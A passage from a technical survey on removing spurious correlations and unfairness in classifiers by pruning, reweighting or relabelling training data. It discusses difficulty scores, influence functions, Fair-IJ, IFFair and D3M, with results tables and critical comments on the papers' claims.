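A likely reason is that training reinforces anything that lowers the loss. If the model can recognise an easy image from its content, the line adds little. On a hard image, the line may be the simplest way to get the right answer. The training curves fit this explanation. With easy images, the model relied on the line at first and later stopped, but with hard images it never stopped. Kim describes the hardest examples as noisy and ambiguous in NC State's press release about the work, *New Technique Overcomes Spurious Correlations Problem in AI* (2025).

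Mulchandani and Kim repeated the test on text. They removed every MultiNLI sentence pair with a negation word, then added "never" to the end of 100 of the 57,498 contradictory pairs. Worst-group accuracy on other pairs ending in "never" was 1.0% when the 100 were the hardest pairs and 55.2% when they were the easiest. Without the cue in training, it was 67.4%. Adding the cue to the easiest pairs still lowered accuracy by 12 points, although Mulchandani and Kim conclude that easy examples don't contribute to the problem.

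### Deleting the hardest examples

For weak cues, their rule is to delete the same share of the hardest examples from every class, which doesn't require knowing what the cue is. Suppose the cue is glasses, and a class has 5,000 men, of whom 500 wear them. Deleting the hardest 10% removes 500 men, including about 50 with glasses, and those 50 contribute most to the model learning the cue.

Mulchandani and Kim first tested the idea on CelebA, using the glasses labels. Deleting the hardest tenth of the images of men with glasses clearly raised accuracy on women with glasses, but deleting up to 97% of the images of those men, starting with the easiest, did not. Deleting a small share of the hardest images in the whole dataset, without using the labels, also helped.

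According to the paper's main text, 10% of the male images had glasses, but the appendix lists 2,500 men with glasses and 2,500 without, which is 50%. If the results come from the 50% version, they are weaker evidence about rare cues.

Some of Hard ImageNet's 15 classes share misleading surroundings. Dog sleds and skis, for example, both tend to appear with snow, trees and people. Mulchandani and Kim trained on 59 dog-sled images with few of these features and 100 ski images, then counted the dog sleds that the model labelled "ski". They tried deleting between 4% and 20% of the data. Deleting the hardest images reduced the confusion but didn't eliminate it, since the plotted error rates run from roughly 15% to 35%.

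The rule changes for strong cues. In Waterbirds, the hardest images are mostly bias-conflicting, and the model needs them, so Mulchandani and Kim use group labels and delete hard examples only from the groups whose cue agrees with the class. The table compares their method's worst-group accuracy (%) with that of other methods.

| Method | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.8 | 65.9 |
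| Just Train Twice | 86.7 | 72.6 |
| Group DRO | 86.0 | 77.7 |
| Retraining the last layer on balanced groups | 90.2 | 71.5 |
| Deleting hard examples that carry the cue | 90.9 | 75.9 |

The paper calls these results state of the art, but group DRO is better on MultiNLI, and the lead on Waterbirds is small enough to be noise.

The Waterbirds gain may also have little to do with difficulty, because the method equalises the class sizes as well. Suppose it deletes three quarters of the waterbirds on water, leaving 264 of them and the 56 on land, or 320 in total. It then keeps only 320 landbirds. If these include all 184 on water, only 136 are on land, and bias-conflicting images make up 37.5% of the data instead of 5%. Idrissi and colleagues reached 89.1% by randomly deleting images until the groups were equal in size. MultiNLI is better evidence that difficulty matters, because deleting the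 easiest pairs that carried the cue brought no improvement.

### Using the weak-cue rule on a strong cue

Someone who doesn't know what the cue is also doesn't know whether it is weak or strong. Fazla and Hashemi incidentally tested the effect of guessing its strength wrong. As baselines for their own method, they trained models on subsets chosen by EL2N, including the 80% of examples with the lowest scores. This is close to Mulchandani and Kim's rule for weak cues, except that their rule deletes an equal share from each class. The table gives worst-group accuracy (%) on four datasets with strong cues.

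| Dataset | Full data | Without a random 20% | Without the hardest 20% | Without the easiest 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81.2 | 79.4 | 28.6 | 81.1 |
| Coloured digits | 56.6 | 36.0 | 0.0 | 55.5 |
| MetaShift | 73.2 | 72.5 | 66.0 | 72.9 |
| UrbanCars-B | 66.0 | 61.9 | 32.7 | 68.8 |

Deleting the hardest fifth of the examples is worse than deleting a random fifth on all four datasets, and on Waterbirds it lowers the score by about 50 points. In the press release, Kim recommends the technique even to people who don't know which cue their model relies on, which is risky advice given these results.

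### Why a strong cue dominates the scores

Fazla and Hashemi prove that a strong enough cue controls the losses at the start of training. In their model, each example has a label y and a cue a, both either +1 or −1, and the cue agrees with the label in a share α of the examples. The strengths β_c and β_s measure how readily the network learns from content and cue. Before training, the expected output is zero, which corresponds to a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. The margin is the output times the label, so it is positive when the model is right. Its initial rate of change is

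½ [β_c + β_s(2α − 1)] if the cue agrees with the label, and

½ [β_c − β_s(2α − 1)] if the cue conflicts with it.

Agreeing and conflicting examples pull the model in opposite directions. The factor 2α − 1 is the share of agreeing examples minus the share of conflicting ones. If β_s(2α − 1) > β_c, the margin of conflicting examples falls at first. Their loss is therefore above log 2 for some initial period, while the loss of agreeing examples is below it.

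In Waterbirds α is 0.95, so the background outweighs the bird if it is more than 1.11 times as strong. The same formula suggests why the glasses were hard to detect. If glasses count as a cue for "male" and their absence as a cue for "female", then in a dataset with equal numbers of men and women, where 10% of the men and none of the women wear glasses, the cue agrees with the label in 55% of images. It would have to be more than ten times as strong as the content to outweigh it.

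The proof assumes that the network is extremely wide, that separate parts of it process the cue and the content, and that the content is equally clear in every example. A more general version lets clarity vary, and the loss on a conflicting example may then not rise at first if its content is clear enough. The theorem doesn't establish how long this initial period lasts, so only experiments support Fazla and Hashemi's broader claim that the cue affects scores throughout training.

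### Scoring the cue and the content separately

Their remedy is to train two models. The cue model trains for a tenth of the usual number of epochs. After each epoch, every example gets the weight

λ = exp(−loss / median loss)

An example with the median loss gets a weight of 0.37, and one with four times that loss gets 0.02. Training therefore gives more weight to examples the model already predicts well, which increases its reliance on the misleading cue.

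The content model trains next, with the cue model frozen. Each training step adds the content model's outputs to the logarithms of the cue model's probabilities, then computes the loss from the sum. Suppose the cue model gives a gull over the sea a 0.95 probability of being a waterbird. The loss is already about 0.05, so the content model has little to learn from this image. For a gull in a forest, the cue model might give "waterbird" a probability of only 0.05. The loss is then about 3.0, and the content model has to recognise the bird to reduce it.

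Each image's cue score is its average loss under the cue model, and its content score is its average loss under the content model. Fazla and Hashemi checked the scores against models trained on birds without backgrounds. For the 100 images with the highest content scores, the two sets of scores had a cosine similarity of 0.92, where 1 means they are proportional.

To choose a subset, the algorithm:

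1. Sorts the images into two clusters according to their losses under the cue model in each epoch, giving images with high cue scores more influence on the cluster centres.
2. Keeps the high-loss cluster, which should contain most of the bias-conflicting images, or a random part of it if it exceeds the budget.
3. Fills the remaining places from the other cluster. If the budget is at least 40% of the data, it takes the images with the easiest content. With a smaller budget, it samples from 50 bins spread over the content scores, so that the subset stays varied.

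With 10% of Waterbirds, this raises worst-group accuracy from 81.2% on the full data to 91.9%, but lowers average accuracy from 98.0% to 92.8%. The next table shows worst-group accuracy (%) for different kept fractions. The last column shows the share of each subset that would be bias-conflicting if the subset included all 240 bias-conflicting images.

| Kept fraction | Random | All conflicting images, rest random (uses group labels) | Fazla and Hashemi | Largest possible conflicting share |
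|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 62.2 | 92.7 | 91.9 | 50% |
| 20% | 73.4 | 87.5 | 90.6 | 25% |
| 40% | 75.5 | 86.6 | 88.6 | 13% |
| 60% | 78.0 | 83.5 | 83.5 | 8% |
| 80% | 79.4 | 81.5 | 83.7 | 6% |

The 10% subset probably works well because it is just large enough to hold the conflicting images and an equal number of others. At that size, choosing the others at random works slightly better than choosing them by content score, so most of the gain must come from finding the conflicting images.

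The content score seems more useful on coloured digits. When Fazla and Hashemi used true group labels in place of the clusters, the score gave 88.3% with a tenth of the data, compared with 71.7% for filling the subset at random (though the random result varied by ±13.8 points between runs). Inferring the groups lowered the result by 4.9 points on this dataset and by 8.6 points on MetaShift with a fifth of the data, but made almost no difference on Waterbirds.

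Using the smaller dataset doesn't reduce the total computation, because computing the scores takes 1.1 times as much computation as an ordinary training run, and the final model then trains for ten times as many epochs on a tenth of the data. But other networks can reuse the subset. On Waterbirds, training on images chosen with one network also raised worst-group accuracy by 8 to 16 points for three other network designs.

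### Which hard examples to delete

Common advice is to keep the hardest examples when data is plentiful. Dharmasiri and colleagues recommend the same when group labels are missing, provided the subset isn't too small. Mulchandani and Kim instead delete hard examples. When the misleading cue is strong, the two recommendations mostly concern different images, as four imaginary photographs of gulls show.

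| Photograph | Ordinary difficulty score | Keep the hardest | Mulchandani and Kim, with group labels | Fazla and Hashemi, 40% or more kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear gull over the sea | Lowest | Delete | Keep | Keep |
| Blurred gull over the sea | Low | Delete | Delete | Delete |
| Clear gull in a forest | High | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Blurred gull in a forest | Highest | Keep | Keep | Keep |

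The blurred gull over the sea counts as fairly easy under an ordinary score because a model can infer the answer from the water. Mulchandani and Kim want to delete it because its content is hard compared with that of other gulls over the sea. The methods differ only in how they treat the clear gull over the sea.

When the cue is weak, the score mostly measures content, and Mulchandani and Kim do contradict the common advice by deleting the images it would keep. *Hard Way, The Only Way* (2026) proves that keeping the hardest examples is optimal for a simple classifier with plentiful data if the preliminary model's decision rule points in the same direction as the true one. A model that has learned to rely on glasses or backgrounds doesn't meet that condition.

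### Do these methods need no group information?

Mulchandani and Kim report in their results table that they used group labels in both training and validation for Waterbirds and MultiNLI. They claim to need no group labels only when the misleading cue is weak. In that setting they report no tuning of training settings, but someone still has to decide how much data to delete. They plot eight pruning levels for CelebA and four for Hard ImageNet, and give no rule for choosing among them. They also measure difficulty after one epoch on some datasets and after five or ten on others.

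Fazla and Hashemi use no group labels to select their subsets or train on them, and they copy their training settings from earlier studies instead of tuning them. The copied settings still bring in some group information, because most of the earlier methods in their comparison used group labels for validation. Settings can greatly affect results. Keeping the tenth of Waterbirds with the highest EL2N scores gave a worst-group accuracy of 68.5% in Dharmasiri and colleagues' experiments and 88.1% in Fazla and Hashemi's.

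Two further choices are specific to Fazla and Hashemi's algorithm. On coloured digits, they always fill the subset with the easiest content because the content scores vary too little for the bins to be useful. A user could notice this lack of variation without group labels. The fraction of data to keep is harder to set. They leave it to the user, and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds ranges from 83.5% to 91.9% depending on the choice. The best of the five fractions they tested was 10% on Waterbirds and UrbanCars-B, 20% on coloured digits and 40% on MetaShift. Average accuracy is a poor guide because on Waterbirds it is highest when 80% of the data is kept, where worst-group accuracy is only 83.7%. The size of the high-loss cluster might be a better guide, but they don't test this.

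Hidden use of group labels is common in this field. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) compares several methods that train without group labels, but selects the final version of every model by worst-group accuracy, which requires them. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) instead infers groups for validation too, and reports that model selection can work without group labels. Data attribution is another way to infer groups.

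### When the data cannot reveal the cue

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, ask when any method could separate content from cue. They assume the data comes from several known environments, such as photographs from different nature reserves. They also assume that the content predicts the label the same way in every environment, while the cue's relation to the label may change.

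In one version of the model, the cue equals the label times a strength μ, plus noise. If μ is the same in every environment, no amount of data can identify the content. Content and cue both predict the label imperfectly, and each does so equally well in every environment, so the data provide no way to tell which one is misleading.

A dataset with no record of where its examples came from is like a single environment, so pruning it depends on an outside assumption. Fazla and Hashemi assume that a model learns the cue first. If the content were easier to learn, their cue model would learn the content instead, and the high-loss cluster might fill with blurred or mislabelled images. Waterbirds is a more favourable case than the theory describes, because its labels match the bird almost perfectly but match the background only 95% of the time.

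Even when the environments differ enough, finding the content can take too much computation. Zhou and colleagues construct cases with as few as two environments in which trying every candidate would find the content from a reasonable number of examples. But any fast algorithm that succeeded in these cases would also solve another search problem that they assume is hard. This worst-case result depends on that assumption, which they motivate with known hard problems but don't derive from them. In small simulations with four stable features hidden among 20, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search, which had 4,845 possible sets of four to consider.

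More varied environments make the task easier. Under further assumptions, the number of examples needed from each environment is proportional to

k(d − k) / (E · γ²)

where d is the number of dimensions in the data, k the number that carry content, E the number of environments and γ a measure of how much the cue's behaviour differs between them. Halving γ quadruples the data needed. Zhou and colleagues therefore advise collecting examples from different environments before collecting more from similar ones.

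They also list conditions under which fast methods work, such as a cue whose correlation with the label visibly changes between environments. Waterbirds, CelebA and coloured digits roughly meet this condition, so success on these benchmarks may not carry over to subtler cues. In their Waterbirds experiments, ordinary training had a worst-group accuracy of 68% when the environments shared a strong background bias and 84% when that shared bias was removed. Group DRO reached only 79% on the biased version. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety, because removing the shared bias also weakens the cue.

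## How are the training examples that make a model unfair found and removed?

A difficulty score measures how badly a model handles an example, but not how the example affects the model's treatment of other people. The direct way to measure that effect is to delete the example, train again and compare the fairness of the two models. Doing this for each of 50,000 training records would take 50,000 training runs. Influence functions, a tool from 1970s statistics, use one trained model to estimate the effect of deleting each record.

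### Estimating the effect of one deletion

Give each training example z_n a weight w_n, so that training minimises the weighted sum of the losses:

θ(w) = argmin over θ of Σ w_n ℓ(z_n, θ)

With every weight at 1, this gives the ordinary model, whose parameters are θ̂. A weight of 0 deletes the example. At the minimum, the gradient of the sum is zero:

Σ w_n ∇ℓ(z_n, θ(w)) = 0

If w_n changes, the parameters must shift to keep the gradient at zero. Differentiating the equation with respect to w_n shows by how much:

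g_n + H · dθ/dw_n = 0, so dθ/dw_n = −H⁻¹ g_n

Here g_n is the gradient of the example's own loss at θ̂, which lists how fast that loss rises with each parameter. H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss, which measures how sharply the total loss curves around θ̂. Deleting the example lowers its weight by 1, so the parameters change by about H⁻¹ g_n. One deletion can move the parameters far in directions where the total loss is nearly flat, because the other examples barely constrain them there.

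The simplest case is a model that predicts a single number θ, with loss (θ − x)²/2. Training sets θ to the mean of the data. Suppose ten data points have a mean of 5, and one of them is 14. That point's gradient g_n is 5 − 14 = −9 and the total curvature H is 10, so the estimated change in θ from deleting the point is −0.9. The other nine points have a mean of 4, so the true change is −1.0. The estimate is slightly too small because it uses the curvature of all ten points instead of the remaining nine.

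Sattigeri, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Infinitesimal Jackknife*, extend this to any fairness measure M that changes smoothly with the parameters. By the chain rule, deleting example n changes M by about

ΔM_n ≈ ∇M(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ g_n

The gradient ∇M lists how M responds to each parameter, and ᵀ means each of its entries is multiplied by the matching entry of H⁻¹ g_n and the products are added. If M is a gap between groups, a negative ΔM_n means deleting the example should make the model fairer. In the example above, if M rises by 0.02 for each unit of θ, deleting the 14 changes M by about −0.018.

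A difficulty score such as GraNd can't replace an influence estimate. Two examples can have gradients of the same length, and therefore the same GraNd score, even though one raises M and the other lowers it.

The demographic parity difference doesn't change smoothly, because it counts yes-or-no decisions. Sattigeri and colleagues replace the decisions with predicted probabilities, so M becomes the gap between the groups' average probabilities on a validation set. The formula needs group labels only for that set. It also requires a twice-differentiable loss, a model at a minimum of that loss, and an invertible Hessian. Logistic regression can meet these conditions, but deep networks usually don't.

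The size of the Hessian is another obstacle, because a model with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries. Sattigeri and colleagues approximate the single vector r = H⁻¹∇M without storing the matrix. Because H is symmetric, each example's influence is then the dot product of r and g_n.

### Deleting examples without retraining

Their method, Fair-IJ, also avoids training a new model. It adds the estimated parameter changes for the chosen examples to the existing parameters:

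θ_fair = θ̂ + Σ H⁻¹ g_m, summing over the examples m to delete

In statistics, "jackknife" means recomputing a result with one observation left out. The approach suits models that are too expensive to retrain, if the training data is still available.

Sattigeri and colleagues prove that deleting every example with a harmful score minimizes the linear estimate of M. In practice, they got better results by deleting only the k most harmful examples, choosing k by measuring fairness on the validation set. The estimates become less accurate as more examples are deleted, and deleting too many can reverse the gap between the groups.

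In tests with small neural networks, using Fair-IJ to adjust for the 500 most influential training examples reduced the demographic parity difference between men and women from 0.18 to 0.01 on Adult, a dataset of US census records. On Coverage, a dataset for predicting which Californians have public health insurance, it reduced the difference between Black and white people from 0.22 to 0.01.

The text results are less convincing. The CivilComments experiment used a linear classifier on top of the language model BERT and compared comments that mention Muslims with all others. The difference fell from 0.246 to 0.011, while balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on toxic and neutral comments, fell from 58.4% to 57.1%. Guessing gives 50%, so the classifier was barely useful to begin with, and predictions that carry little information are easier to equalise.

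*Understanding Instance-Level Impact of Fairness Constraints* (Wang, Wang and Liu, 2022) removes the examples with the smallest effect on fairness in either direction, then trains a new model with a penalty for demographic disparity. Examples that make the model much less fair therefore stay in the data, and the penalty has to counteract them.

Their estimate does without the Hessian. It imagines undoing one small training step on example i, which changes the model's output f for person j in proportion to

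Θ(x_i, x_j) = ∇f(x_i) · ∇f(x_j)

The neural tangent kernel is large when the same parameters strongly affect a model's outputs on two examples. Wang and colleagues use a toy classifier with one feature and a threshold to explain why deleting low-influence examples can help. The low-influence examples lie near the threshold, and giving them less weight moves the threshold to a point where the groups' acceptance rates are closer.

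On a version of the Adult dataset balanced by class and sex, the best trade-off came from keeping 20 to 40% of the data. With less than 40% kept, the fairness gap was much smaller than with random pruning, even though the randomly pruned models had the same fairness penalty. Accuracy held up until about 20%, and the gap became large again below 10%. For toxic comments, with race as the group attribute, the model's predictions became uninformative below 20%.

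On the Adult dataset, pruning gave a similar trade-off to an existing method that trains on all the data under a fairness constraint. Pruning therefore made the dataset smaller but did not make the model fairer than the constraint alone could.

### Reducing weights while protecting accuracy

Whole-group quotas treat every member alike. Li and Liu (2022), in *Achieving Fairness at No Utility Cost via Data Reweighing with Influence*, suspect that much unfairness comes from particular bad labels, such as a "qualified" label for an unqualified member of a favoured group. They want to reduce the weight of only those examples.

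Each example gets two influence estimates: ΔM_i, the effect of deleting it on the fairness gap, and ΔL_i, the effect on the total validation loss. If v_i is the share of its weight to remove, the best choice solves a linear program:

minimise Σ v_i, subject to Σ v_i ΔM_i = −M, Σ v_i ΔL_i ≤ 0 and 0 ≤ v_i ≤ 1

The conditions require closing the gap M without raising the loss, and the objective minimizes the change to the data. Suppose the gap is 0.10 and only two examples, with unrealistically large effects, are candidates for removal. Deleting A reduces the gap by 0.06 and the loss by 0.02. Deleting B reduces the gap by 0.08 but raises the loss by 0.04. Without the loss condition, the smallest change that closes the gap would be to delete all of B and a third of A. That would raise the loss, so the program instead deletes all of A and half of B, which closes the gap and leaves the loss unchanged.

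Li and Liu prove that reducing the weights of training examples can narrow the gap without raising the loss, as long as the gradients of the gap and the loss are linearly independent and the training gradients span every direction in parameter space. Reductions alone are enough because the gradients of all the training examples sum to zero at θ̂, so increasing one example's weight has the same first-order effect as reducing the weights of all the others.

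The theorem applies to the linear estimates on validation data, and it guarantees some improvement but not a closed gap. If no solution closes the gap, a second linear program narrows it as far as possible within a limit on the weight removed. Li and Liu also tune the two conditions on the validation set to compensate for estimation errors.

They report achieving equality of opportunity, which compares people whose true label is positive, without losing accuracy. Demographic parity can require a loss of accuracy. If 40% of men and 30% of women in a dataset repay their loans, a perfect predictor has a demographic parity difference of 10 percentage points, and removing that difference requires some wrong predictions.

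Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) retested the method in *IFFair*, using logistic regression on seven datasets, and found the same pattern. On four of the datasets, the version for demographic parity lost 0.3 to 2.5 points of accuracy, while a version for false positive rates lost at most 0.3 points. Neither version gave a valid result on the other three.

The IFFair method estimates how deleting an example would change each group's total loss. If the deletion would help the disadvantaged group more than the other, the example becomes a candidate for less weight. One version gives the same weight to all examples whose deletion would help the disadvantaged group and hurt the other. Another solves a linear program to give each example its own weight, with a limit on how much accuracy can drop.

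The table shows results for the individual weights on a small neural network, with influence estimated from its last layer only. The comparison method weights each combination of group and label in inverse proportion to its frequency. Each figure is the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates, with accuracy (%) in brackets.

| Dataset | Equal weights | Weights by group and label | IFFair |
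|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 0.12 (96.9) | 0.05 (92.7) | 0.02 (96.8) |
| German Credit | 0.20 (76.0) | 0.43 (76.0) | 0.05 (79.0) |
| LSAC (law students) | 0.16 (90.6) | 0.13 (77.1) | 0.12 (90.7) |
| Adult | 0.20 (84.2) | 0.11 (80.3) | 0.14 (84.1) |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.28 (62.0) | 0.08 (59.2) | 0.12 (61.7) |
| Communities and Crime | 0.37 (81.0) | 0.22 (74.4) | 0.28 (79.5) |
| MEPS (medical survey) | 0.20 (85.2) | 0.10 (78.5) | 0.07 (85.2) |

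IFFair has the smallest gap on four of the seven datasets and never lowers accuracy by more than 1.5 points. Weighting by group and label gives smaller gaps on Adult, COMPAS and Communities and Crime, but lowers accuracy by 3 to 7 points. The results have no error bars, and the German Credit figures are especially uncertain because that dataset has only 1,000 records. IFFair also reduced the other three fairness measures that Yang and colleagues checked on all seven datasets.

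*FairIF* (Wang, Wu and He, 2024) presents a similar method for larger networks and for training data without group labels, requiring those labels only for a small validation set. The method uses influence estimates to find weights that should make the true positive and true negative rates equal across groups, then retrains the same network with those weights. Unlike Li and Liu's method, it can raise weights as well as lower them.

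Chhabra, Li and colleagues (2024), in *"What Data Benefits My Classifier?"*, use influence to improve accuracy, fairness and robustness to adversarial attacks. Their trimming algorithm deletes a limited number of the examples that most harm the chosen measure. They also fit a decision tree that predicts influence from an example's features, to show what kinds of examples are harmful.

### D3M: deleting what hurts the worst groups

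For image networks, Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, estimate influence with a method called TRAK. It treats a network's output on a validation example z as a sum of contributions from the examples in its training set S:

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ Σ τ_i(z), summing over the training examples i in S

Here p is the probability that the network gives to the true class of z. The attribution τ_i(z) is positive if training example i helps the network classify z and negative if it hurts. The full algorithm has six steps:

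1. Train a network, and compute the gradient of log(p / (1 − p)) for every training and validation example.
2. Multiply each gradient by a random matrix, which compresses it into a much shorter vector φ.
3. Compute the attributions τ_i(z) = φ(z)ᵀ (Σ φ_j φ_jᵀ)⁻¹ φ_i (1 − p_i), where the sum runs over all training examples j and p_i is the probability that the network gives to the true class of i. Repeat with other networks and average the results.
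4. Average the attributions over the validation examples in each group g, which gives τ_i(g).
5. Combine the group averages into an alignment score, where ℓ_g is the ordinary model's loss on group g: A_i = Σ exp(βℓ_g) τ_i(g) / Σ exp(βℓ_g), with both sums over the groups.
6. Delete every training example with a negative score, and train a new network on the rest.

The matrix in step 3 plays the role of the Hessian, and it is small enough to invert because the vectors are short. The factor (1 − p_i) converts the gradient of log(p / (1 − p)) into the gradient of the loss, up to its sign. (The formula in the D3M paper has the probability for z in this place, probably by mistake.)

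To illustrate step 5, suppose the ordinary model has a loss of 0.2 on one group and 1.0 on another. A training example has an average attribution of +0.03 for the low-loss group and −0.02 for the high-loss group. With β = 1, the groups' weights are exp(0.2) ≈ 1.22 and exp(1.0) ≈ 2.72, or 31% and 69% of the total. The example's score is 0.31 × 0.03 − 0.69 × 0.02 ≈ −0.0045, so D3M deletes it.

The setting β controls how much the high-loss group counts. With β = 0, the groups count equally, and the same example would score +0.005 and stay. It would be deleted at any β above about 0.51. Jain and colleagues set β to 1 without tuning it.

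The next table shows worst-group accuracy (%) on four tasks. In CelebA-Age, the network labels faces as young or old, and young women and old men outnumber the other groups by four to one. DFR retrains only the network's last layer, using validation data with balanced groups.

| Method | Group labels used | CelebA-Age | CelebA-Blond | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 56.7 | 45.9 | 57.9 | 67.2 |
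| Auto-D3M | None | 76.0 | 83.8 | 81.0 | 75.0 |
| D3M | Validation | 75.6 | 90.0 | 87.2 | 76.0 |
| DFR | Validation | 70.4 | 88.4 | 89.0 | 74.7 |
| Groups cut to equal size | Training and validation | 68.5 | 88.3 | 85.5 | 67.8 |
| Groups reweighted | Training and validation | 75.6 | 88.4 | 81.2 | 68.4 |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 74.8 | 90.6 | 72.5 | 77.7 |

On every dataset, D3M beats cutting the groups to equal size, by 7 to 8 points on CelebA-Age and MultiNLI and by less than 2 on the others. Average accuracy with all groups counted equally also rises on every dataset, for example from 83.4% to 91.5% on Waterbirds, so the gain does not come from lowering accuracy on the other groups. DFR does better on Waterbirds, where the validation set contains 133 images from the worst group and the training set only 56.

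Some of the leads are too small to mean much. On CelebA-Blond, the test set has 180 blond men, so a measured accuracy of 90% has a standard error of about 2 points. The competing methods may also perform worse here than they could. Idrissi and colleagues, using a different setup, got 87.1% on Waterbirds with group DRO, compared with 72.5% in this table.

### How many examples D3M removes, and which

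CelebA-Age has 40,000 training images from the large groups and 10,000 from the small ones, so balancing the groups means deleting 30,000. Jain and colleagues report that D3M needs to delete only about 10,000, a fifth of the dataset. Elsewhere in the paper, they say it deletes fewer examples than balancing by a factor of 2.4, which would mean 12,500. Deleting every example with a negative score removes slightly more than the best number.

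The method keeps more data but uses more computation. Jain and colleagues averaged the attributions over 100 networks, each trained on half the data.

They used CelebA's other annotations to find which kinds of faces had the most negative scores in CelebA-Age. The five lowest-scoring kinds were "young" people with grey or blond hair, and "old" people with stubble, bushy eyebrows or sideburns. Many of the images had annotation errors, such as platinum blond hair recorded as grey.

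Stereotypes in the data probably explain much of the harm. Stubble, bushy eyebrows and sideburns are mostly male features, so labelling faces with them "old" teaches the network to treat a masculine appearance as a sign of age, which hurts young men. Most blond people in CelebA are women, so labelling blond faces "young" teaches the network to treat a feminine appearance as a sign of youth, which hurts old women.

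Deleting all images in these five categories raised worst-group accuracy from 56.7% to 68.4%, while deleting the individual images that D3M selected raised it to 75.6%. Choosing images by simple descriptions therefore achieved more than half of D3M's gain, and a person can check whether such descriptions make sense.

### Finding the groups automatically

No method can guarantee good worst-group accuracy without any group labels, because someone could always define a group that contains only the model's mistakes. Auto-D3M assumes that the groups people care about depend on different training examples. For instance, training photographs of waterbirds on land help a model classify another waterbird on land, while photographs of landbirds in forests make that bird harder to classify.

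For each class, the method stacks the attributions into a matrix with one row per validation example. It finds the direction in which the rows differ most (the top principal component) and splits the examples by their position along it. The threshold puts 35% of the class in the group with lower accuracy. These two inferred groups replace the group labels in D3M.

Auto-D3M matches D3M on CelebA-Age and falls about 6 points behind on CelebA-Blond and Waterbirds, but still does far better than ordinary training. For MultiNLI, Jain and colleagues looked through the components and picked one that separated sentences with negation from those without, so that result isn't fully automatic.

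They also applied the method to ImageNet, which has no group labels. In four of the classes they examined, the top component separated red wolves by whether their coats were red, tench (a fish) by whether a person was in the picture, cauliflowers by whether they were cooked, and strawberries by whether they were on a plate. The table shows worst-group accuracy (%) for each class. For the D3M column, people sorted the validation images into groups after seeing these patterns.

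| Class | Ordinary training | D3M | Auto-D3M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red wolf | 22.6 | 52.4 | 39.3 |
| Tench | 78.1 | 86.9 | 80.0 |
| Cauliflower | 63.6 | 79.6 | 79.4 |
| Strawberry | 35.6 | 51.9 | 50.5 |

Accuracy over all of ImageNet fell by less than 0.3 points. But each class has only 50 test images, so one group may contain about 20, and the 2-point gain for tench could easily be chance. Each correction also targets only one class.

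### Label errors and small groups

Ordinary labelling mistakes, like those in CelebA-Age, may contribute to unfairness. Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics*, cite audits that found errors in 30% of a sample of Google's emotion labels and in up to 37% of the annotations of MS COCO, a large image dataset. To measure how much such errors affect unfairness, they flipped labels at random in four tabular datasets and one text dataset.

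The main measure was calibration error. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it gives a probability of 70%. On every dataset, flipping training labels changed the calibration error more for the smallest group than for the largest, and flipping 5% of labels was enough for a significant change. This is probably because a group of 10,000 with 10% of its labels wrong still has 9,000 correct examples to learn from, while a group of 100 has only 90. Larger networks were less sensitive to flipped labels than simple models.

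On a two-class version of CIFAR-10 with a 30% minority, training methods designed for noisy labels kept the majority's calibration stable until about a quarter of the labels were wrong, but the minority's calibration worsened even when few labels were wrong.

Errors in test labels distort fairness measurements. On an income-prediction task, flipping 10% of test labels changed the measured calibration error by at least 20%, although the model stayed the same. The effect was again larger for the smallest group, so a fairness audit can be least reliable for a group it is meant to protect.

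Adebayo and colleagues flipped labels at random, evenly across the data. Real mistakes may be concentrated in one group, which could be worse for that group. They may also harm training less than random flips do, as the researchers acknowledge.

They then tried to find the flipped labels by estimating how much each training label affects group calibration. Among the 50 highest-ranked examples, the share with flipped labels was 10 to 40% higher than with the alternative methods. Ranking by the trained model's loss worked poorly because a model can memorise wrong labels and so have a low loss on them. Scores like EL2N and forgetting avoid this problem by recording errors while the model is still learning. Fifty examples is also a small test, since one of the datasets has over 195,000 records and would contain roughly 20,000 or more flipped labels.

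### Relabelling instead of deleting

Once a suspicious example has been found, correcting its label is an alternative to deleting it. Relabelling amounts to deleting the old version and adding a new one, so the formula for its effect on fairness contains both gradients:

ΔM ≈ ∇M(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ (g_old − g_new)

In logistic regression, an example's gradient is (p − y)x, where x lists its features, y is its label (0 or 1) and p is the predicted probability of 1. Suppose a loan applicant has the label 0, for "reject", and the model predicts a 0.2 probability of approval. The gradient is 0.2x with that label and −0.8x if the label is changed to 1. Deleting the applicant moves the parameters in proportion to 0.2x, while relabelling moves them in proportion to x, five times as far.

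Adebayo and colleagues flipped the labels of the 20% of training examples with the highest influence on calibration and trained a logistic regression for one more epoch. Calibration improved for every group, and most for the smallest. But they had corrupted exactly 20% of the labels beforehand, and someone with real data wouldn't know how many to change.

Yao and Liu (2023), in *On the Cause of Unfairness*, compare relabelling with deletion and with two more elaborate changes. For the latter two, they use a generative network to estimate what a person's record would look like if the person belonged to another group or if one feature were different. For each kind of change, they replace the examples with the highest estimated influence and retrain the model.

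Relabelling was highly effective on COMPAS, Adult and CelebA, but not on a synthetic dataset whose labels were all correct. When Yao and Liu added label errors to the synthetic data, relabelling became more effective, which supports their view that wrong labels cause part of the unfairness in the real datasets. Deleting examples could do damage on the synthetic data, which started with only 1,000 examples. Changing people's group helped in most cases, especially with demographic parity, and mostly moved people from the majority to the minority.

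A high influence score shows that reversing a label should narrow the gap, which can be true even when the label is correct. Flipping labels automatically may therefore make the data less accurate while improving the fairness measure. Li and Liu only reweight examples, partly because training on altered records could be legally questionable. Adebayo and colleagues suggest using the ranking to decide which labels an expert should check first.

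## How far can influence estimates be trusted?

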